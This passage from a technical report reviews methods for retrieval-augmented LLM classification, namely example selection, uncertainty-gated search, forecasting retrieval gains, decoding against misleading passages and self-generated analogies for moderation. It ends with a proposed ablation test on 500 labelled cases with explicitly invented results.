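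This helps explain the four abstentions on satirical stories. The model abstained for lack of evidence about the event, while the fact-checkers had accepted evidence about the source. An organisation that wants its classifier to follow the fact-checkers' practice could state in the codebook that evidence about the source is acceptable.

AVeriTeC tries to prevent leaks by accepting only evidence that was available before the claim. A second annotator also reaches a verdict from the evidence independently, to check that it is sufficient. But the small libraries that Pavlíček and colleagues built from AVeriTeC contained the annotators' written answers, which sometimes state the fact-checker's conclusion. The 65% accuracy with those libraries may therefore be too high, and some of the fall to 36% may come from losing these hints.

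## Trials of remedies

Some faults can be fixed directly. Staff can relabel an outdated library, and a fact-checking prompt can make the model restate a claim and quote the deciding words before it gives a verdict. Other faults are harder to fix. Longer reasoning and written warnings, for example, did little to make the guardrails more consistent. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 change more of the pipeline.

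### Choosing examples by their predicted labels

In the double-charge prompt, Cancellation tickets ranked first because they shared the message's opening words. *Learn to Select* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, TopK + L2D, to correct such rankings. It retrieves the 30 training texts most similar to the input. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same training data, then estimates the probability of each label for the input and for each candidate. The method favours candidates whose estimates resemble the input's.

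It measures the resemblance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the set of label probabilities for the input, Q the set for a candidate, and M their average, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Each candidate's final score is the average of its cosine similarity and 1 − JS, and the eight highest-scoring candidates go into the prompt.

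Suppose RoBERTa assigns the double-charge message a probability of 70% for Billing and 30% for Cancellation, and assigns 90% to the correct label for each past ticket. The divergence is 0.05 for the Billing tickets and 0.30 for the Cancellation tickets. The top Billing ticket, with a similarity of 0.81, now scores 0.88, while the top Cancellation ticket, with a similarity of 0.86, scores 0.78. Both Billing tickets now rank above all three Cancellation tickets. But if RoBERTa had assigned 70% to Cancellation, the same calculation would have ranked all three Cancellation tickets first and made the prompt more misleading than before.

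So the method does pass on the small model's guess, and the question is how much of its benefit comes from that. With Qwen2.5-7B as the large model, average accuracy over seven tasks was 76.3% with random examples, 81.6% with the nearest ones and 84.0% with TopK + L2D. RoBERTa's own accuracy is available for four of the tasks:

| Task | RoBERTa alone | Qwen, nearest examples | Qwen, TopK + L2D |
|---|---|---|---|
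| Film reviews, five grades | 55.1% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 96.9% | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| Customer reviews | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 91.8% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

Qwen gained most on the first two tasks, where RoBERTa was the better classifier, and ended up just below RoBERTa's accuracy. That is what one would expect if Qwen were mostly picking up RoBERTa's guesses. On the other two tasks Qwen was already better and gained about a point or less, but it did finish above both starting scores, so the guesses don't explain everything. (RoBERTa's scores appear to come from a held-out part of the training data rather than the test set, so differences of a point or two between the columns mean little.)

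The method is hard to justify for weaker large models. Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 mini averaged 79.3% and 79.8% on these four tasks with RoBERTa's help, while RoBERTa alone averaged 84.0%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that small models like RoBERTa usually do better by themselves. They don't report how often the large model was right when RoBERTa was wrong, which would show how much the large model depends on RoBERTa's guess. The method also brings back the labelling and retraining that a fine-tuned classifier needs.

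### Searching only when the model is uncertain

Retrieval can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so another approach is to search only when the model seems unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this to a two-label task, marking a model's answer to a factual question as correct or incorrect. The judging model first decides from memory. If it is confident, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the model again. If the model is still unsure, the system abstains and leaves the case to a person.

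The system measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one verdict. It has one entropy threshold for the first verdict and another for the second. To set them, the researchers tried many pairs on 1,000 labelled cases. For each pair, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then used the exact Clopper-Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target, such as 20%.

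A low target needs a lot of evidence. If m accepted cases contain no errors at all, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/m}$$

Even with a perfect record, it takes 59 accepted cases to bring the limit below 5%.

The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than the target. That rate is an average over all accepted verdicts, so the rate for a rare category could be far higher. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, that the models and the task stay the same, and that searches keep returning evidence of similar quality. The last assumption held in one test. About three months later, fewer than half of the search results were the same pages, but the average error rate stayed below every target.

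A more serious gap is that the proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the researchers picked the best of many pairs on the same data. Badshah and colleagues say so in an appendix and test a stricter version that allows for the choice. The table shows the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B gave an accepted verdict with a 20% target, on two collections of questions:

| Procedure | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
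|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 59% | 5% |
| Second prompt, but no search results | 83% | 57% |
| Second prompt with search results | 100% | 74% |
| Search results and stricter thresholds | 93% | 30% |

Only the stricter version has the full guarantee, and on HotpotQA it accepts fewer than half as many verdicts as the ordinary version. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, so the number of verdicts that could be accepted with the full guarantee lies somewhere between the two versions' totals. With the ordinary thresholds, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the target in every configuration, though individual splits may have exceeded it.

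The second row of the table shows that most of the increase on HotpotQA came from repeating the question with the retrieval prompt, even when the space for search results was empty. The search results added another 17 points. The paper overlooks this row when it credits the retrieved evidence and compares its 74% with "at most 0.07" for the controls without retrieval.

On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B was right 84% of the time with search results, so always searching would have met the 20% target without any abstention. Routing there mainly saves searches, and the number saved depends on the model. With the same target, Qwen3-14B answered 45% of cases from memory and the smaller Qwen3-4B only 9%.

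Badshah and colleagues sort the errors that survive the search into four classes, without counting them:

- The question is ambiguous, and the search returns pages about something else.
- The pages are relevant but lack the deciding fact.
- The deciding fact is there, but the model misreads it, for example by answering "incorrect" because the wording differs.
- The reference label itself is doubtful. Another language model had produced these labels by comparing each answer with a known one.

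The second threshold is meant to send such cases to a person. It is most likely to catch cases where search results made the model less certain, which happened 14 to 29% of the time, depending on the collection. The system does not catch mistakes that the model makes confidently at the first step. For example, Qwen3-14B stated from memory that the flag of Chad is plain green. If its entropy was low enough, the system would accept that verdict without searching.

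### Forecasting the gain before deployment

A company may also want to know whether retrieval is worth building at all. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, forecast the average gain of a whole set-up (a model, a task and a retriever) rather than decide input by input. They run the model on a small labelled sample three times: without retrieval, with only supportive material, and with only misleading material. If G₊ and G₋ are the changes in score with supportive and misleading material, and ρ is the share of supportive items that a retriever returns, the simplest forecast is

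$$\text{gain}=\rho\,G_{+}+(1-\rho)\,G_{-}$$

Suppose supportive examples raise accuracy by 20 points and misleading ones lower it by 15. A retriever whose results are 60% supportive should then raise accuracy by 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, and one whose results are less than about 43% supportive should lower it. To compare a second retriever, the company only has to run that retriever's searches and measure ρ, the share of supportive results, with no further calls to the language model.

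The full rule recommends retrieval only if the search separates useful from useless material by at least five points more than an uninformative baseline, and the 95% confidence interval for the forecast gain lies entirely above zero. In ten trials on different tasks, the rule agreed with the later test results nine times. Its one error was failing to recommend retrieval where it brought a gain of 6.7 points. Always advising against retrieval would have been right seven times, so the ten trials are a modest test of the rule.

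One of the ten is close to this report's subject. The task was to classify the emotion in recordings of speech and song. EviCast recommended retrieval, in this case of the labels of the nearest recordings, and accuracy on the test recordings rose by 27.5 points.

EviCast's advantage over direct testing is clearest when there are many retrievers to compare. For 14 retrieval set-ups on HotpotQA, EviCast made 96 model calls and its forecasts were off by 2.75 points on average. Testing each set-up directly on the same 32 questions took 480 calls, and the small samples made those estimates less accurate, with an average error of 9.59 points. The advantage was smaller with four retrievers and the same number of calls for both methods. EviCast's average error was 5.73 points with 160 calls and 3.86 with 512, compared with 6.85 and 3.92 for direct testing.

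The simple formula assumes that the effect of a half-supportive set of results lies midway between those of a fully supportive set and a fully misleading one. Labelled examples could easily break this assumption. Suppose 60% of retrieved neighbours have the right label on average, and the model follows the majority of five. If every input has three right neighbours, the model is always right. If 60% of inputs have five right neighbours and the rest have none, it is right only 60% of the time. The formula gives the same forecast in both cases. Wang and colleagues show that one further run with partly supportive material can measure this error. They also offer a version that separates different kinds of evidence, which matters when an answer depends on a chain of facts. On two-step questions, a passage containing the final answer raised Qwen's score by 51 points, while a passage containing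 only the intermediate link raised it by less than five.

### Weighing the passage against memory

A company that has decided to retrieve still has to deal with passages that give a wrong answer. Intent-guided decoding, the method Jin and colleagues propose, changes how the model picks each token. It runs the model in three ways at once: with the full prompt, with only the most relevant snippet of the retrieved text, and with no retrieved text. For the last, it averages three differently worded prompts. It then combines the probabilities for each possible next token v:

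$$p_{\text{final}}(v)\propto p_{\text{full}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{snippet}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive λ moves the answer towards the retrieved text, and a negative λ moves it towards the model's memory. When the text and the memory agree, λ is near zero. When they disagree, the sign of λ depends on which has the higher confidence and on whether the user asked for the truth or for the document's claim. In the clearest cases, the method skips this calculation and returns the answer from memory.

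In an invented classification example, the full prompt gives Cancellation a probability of 0.6 and Billing 0.4, the snippet gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and memory gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = −0.5, the weight of Cancellation becomes 0.6 × 4^(−0.5) = 0.3, and the weight of Billing becomes 0.4 × 0.25^(−0.5) = 0.8. The answer changes to Billing, with a probability of 0.73.

Jin and colleagues tested five open models on short factual questions, with prompts that asked for the truth. The largest gain came on one set of misleading passages, where Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 75.4%. When the passages were correct, the method lowered accuracy on every test, by 0.6 to 7.2 points.

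Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the retrieved passages are misleading. For Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy rose by about 44 points on misleading passages and fell by about 5 on correct ones. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if more than about one passage in ten is misleading. Half of the benchmarks were misleading by design, which inflates the overall average.

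Many errors remain even where the method works well. Across the five models, the share of answers that repeated the misleading passage fell from 57.9% to 22.5%, and 58.3% of answers were right. Most of the rest were wrong in other ways, since a model cannot recover a fact it never learned. The method also needs token probabilities, which rules out some commercial models, and it runs several prompts for every answer.

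When a model classifies under an organisation's own rules, falling back on its memory may be a mistake. Its memory reflects ordinary usage, and a library often exists because its labels differ from that usage. The opposite setting, in which the user asks the model to follow the supplied text, looks more useful here. It raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B followed passages that contradicted common knowledge from 82.5% to 90.1%. It would also make the model follow an outdated library more closely. Jin and colleagues did not test either setting on classification.

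### Analogies the model writes itself

A retriever can only return existing cases, and the nearest ones may share little with the input except its topic. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) uses retrieval only during training, to teach a content moderation model to generate its own comparable cases.

They start with 7,200 labelled Chinese posts. For each post, they retrieve the 32 most similar ones and have DeepSeek-R1 compare the post with these precedents and explain which category fits. If its conclusion doesn't match the human label, it gets a second try. They then fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B to produce the explanation and the label from the post alone. Finally, they train it to prefer explanations written with retrieved precedents over those written without them. In use, the model needs no library. It writes a few similar cases itself, compares the post with them and gives a category.

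The test set had 250 posts in each of six categories. The table shows F1 for the full set and for the two categories where CARO gained most over ordinary fine-tuning:

| Method, all with Qwen2.5-7B | Average | Bias | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Cases written by a second model, no training | 72.9 | 67.6 | 54.6 |
| Class-RAG | 75.5 | 68.0 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 84.2 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
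| CARO | 89.2 | 81.2 | 74.6 |

CARO scores 25 points higher than the untrained model, and fine-tuning on the labels alone accounts for 20 of those points. The remaining five-point improvement is concentrated on posts whose topic is a poor guide to the correct label. For example, one harmless post objects to someone mentioning that a roommate comes from Inner Mongolia. CARO compared it with similar objections about other regions. The comparison cases from the untrained Qwen model included an insult about people from another region, which could make the post look worse than it is.

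Analogies seem to matter more than reasoning in general, since fine-tuning on explanations without them scored 80.0, below fine-tuning on labels alone. Most of CARO's gain came from the first round of fine-tuning and the second tries, which together brought the score to 88.8. The final stage added only 0.4 points, though it raised the share of answers with an explicit analogy from 93.5% to 99.3%.

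CARO generates about 333 extra tokens for each post, which is a lot of extra computation on a large platform. It also lacks the main convenience of a library, which is that staff can edit an entry when the policy changes. With CARO, they have to retrain the model. Moderators can't look up the precedents either, because the model makes them up, and nobody has checked their labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CARO may produce misleading analogies in unusual cases, but they don't report how often.

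### A test with 500 labelled cases

None of these trials can tell an organisation which fault its own classifier has. For a library of labelled examples, it can find out with 500 labelled test cases that are not in the library. The ordinary retrieval prompt is the reference, and each of five further arms changes one thing:

| Arm | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | Retrieved examples spoil labels that the model had right |
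| Random examples | The benefit comes from seeing any examples, so the search adds little |
| Direct nearest-neighbour vote | The language model adds little to the search |
| Retrieval with two labels swapped | The model follows the examples' labels over the codebook |
| Near-duplicates removed from the library | The score depends on texts the library has almost seen before |

All the arms use the same 500 cases, so that the organisation can count the labels that change between them. For the swap, it picks two common labels that people confuse and exchanges them on the retrieved examples, as Mishra and colleagues did. The reference and the four arms other than the vote take 2,500 calls to the model. Running the reference a second time is worth the extra 500 calls, because it shows how many labels change by chance.

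Duplicates need the most care. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied the coding of purchases made by two American state governments, which repeatedly buy the same things. After a random split of the Californian records, 60.7% of test items had the same text as a training item. Copying the code of the nearest training item gave the right answer for 53.0% of repeated texts and 29.2% of new ones. In a commercial system, reviewers accepted 32.4% of suggestions for new items, which is much closer to the 29.2% accuracy on new texts.

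Looking for duplicates also exposes inconsistent labels. In the Californian records, 47.6% of rows had text that appeared under more than one code. No classifier given only the text could exceed 79.4% on them, and Gupta notes that a higher published score would suggest a leak or a different dataset.

No similarity cut-off cleanly separates near-duplicates from other texts. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), on mathematics problems, removed library entries with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a test question. On one benchmark, the nearest remaining entry still had an average similarity of about 0.86, so a slightly lower cut-off would have removed many more. Comparing texts can also miss those that come from the same source. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) removed 29% of its test records after checking for shared wording, but 30% of the rest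 still shared a source with training records. An organisation should therefore also remove library entries from the same customer, conversation or document as a test case.

Five hundred cases are enough to find large effects. If 100 labels flip between two arms, the numbers of helpful and harmful flips must differ by at least 20, or four percentage points, to pass McNemar's test at the usual threshold. The test is almost uninformative for a category with ten cases, so the organisation would have to collect more.

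The following results are invented. The subscription company from the double-charge example runs the test on 500 support messages:

| Arm | Right, full library | Right, near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 380 (76%) | 380 (76%) |
| Random examples | 390 (78%) | 390 (78%) |
| Direct nearest-neighbour vote | 420 (84%) | 390 (78%) |
| Retrieval | 430 (86%) | 405 (81%) |

With the full library, retrieval produces 80 helpful and 30 harmful flips, giving a McNemar statistic of 50²/110 = 22.7. But the vote gets only ten fewer messages right than the language model with retrieval, so the model contributes little beyond the search.

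Without near-duplicates, half of the gain disappears. Retrieval still beats no retrieval, with 62 helpful and 37 harmful flips, for a statistic of 25²/99 = 6.3. Its lead over random examples is less certain. It corrects 48 of the errors made with random examples but introduces 33 new ones, for a statistic of 15²/81 = 2.8. For new kinds of message, the company can't yet tell whether the search is better than a fixed set of examples. If customers repeat themselves as often as in the test, 86% is a fair estimate of current accuracy, but 81% would be closer after the launch of a new product.

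In the swap arm, the company swaps the Billing and Cancellation labels on the retrieved tickets. Of the 300 messages that had received one of these labels, 180 now receive the other, even though the codebook in the prompt is still correct. So editing the codebook won't be enough the next time the company changes its rule about double charges.

The company then reads the 37 harmful flips and finds that 22 are messages mentioning both a cancellation and a payment, which the retrieved tickets led the model to label as Cancellation. It adds a dozen such messages to the library, labelled according to the rule. It needs new test cases to find out whether this worked, because it used the current ones to choose the additions.
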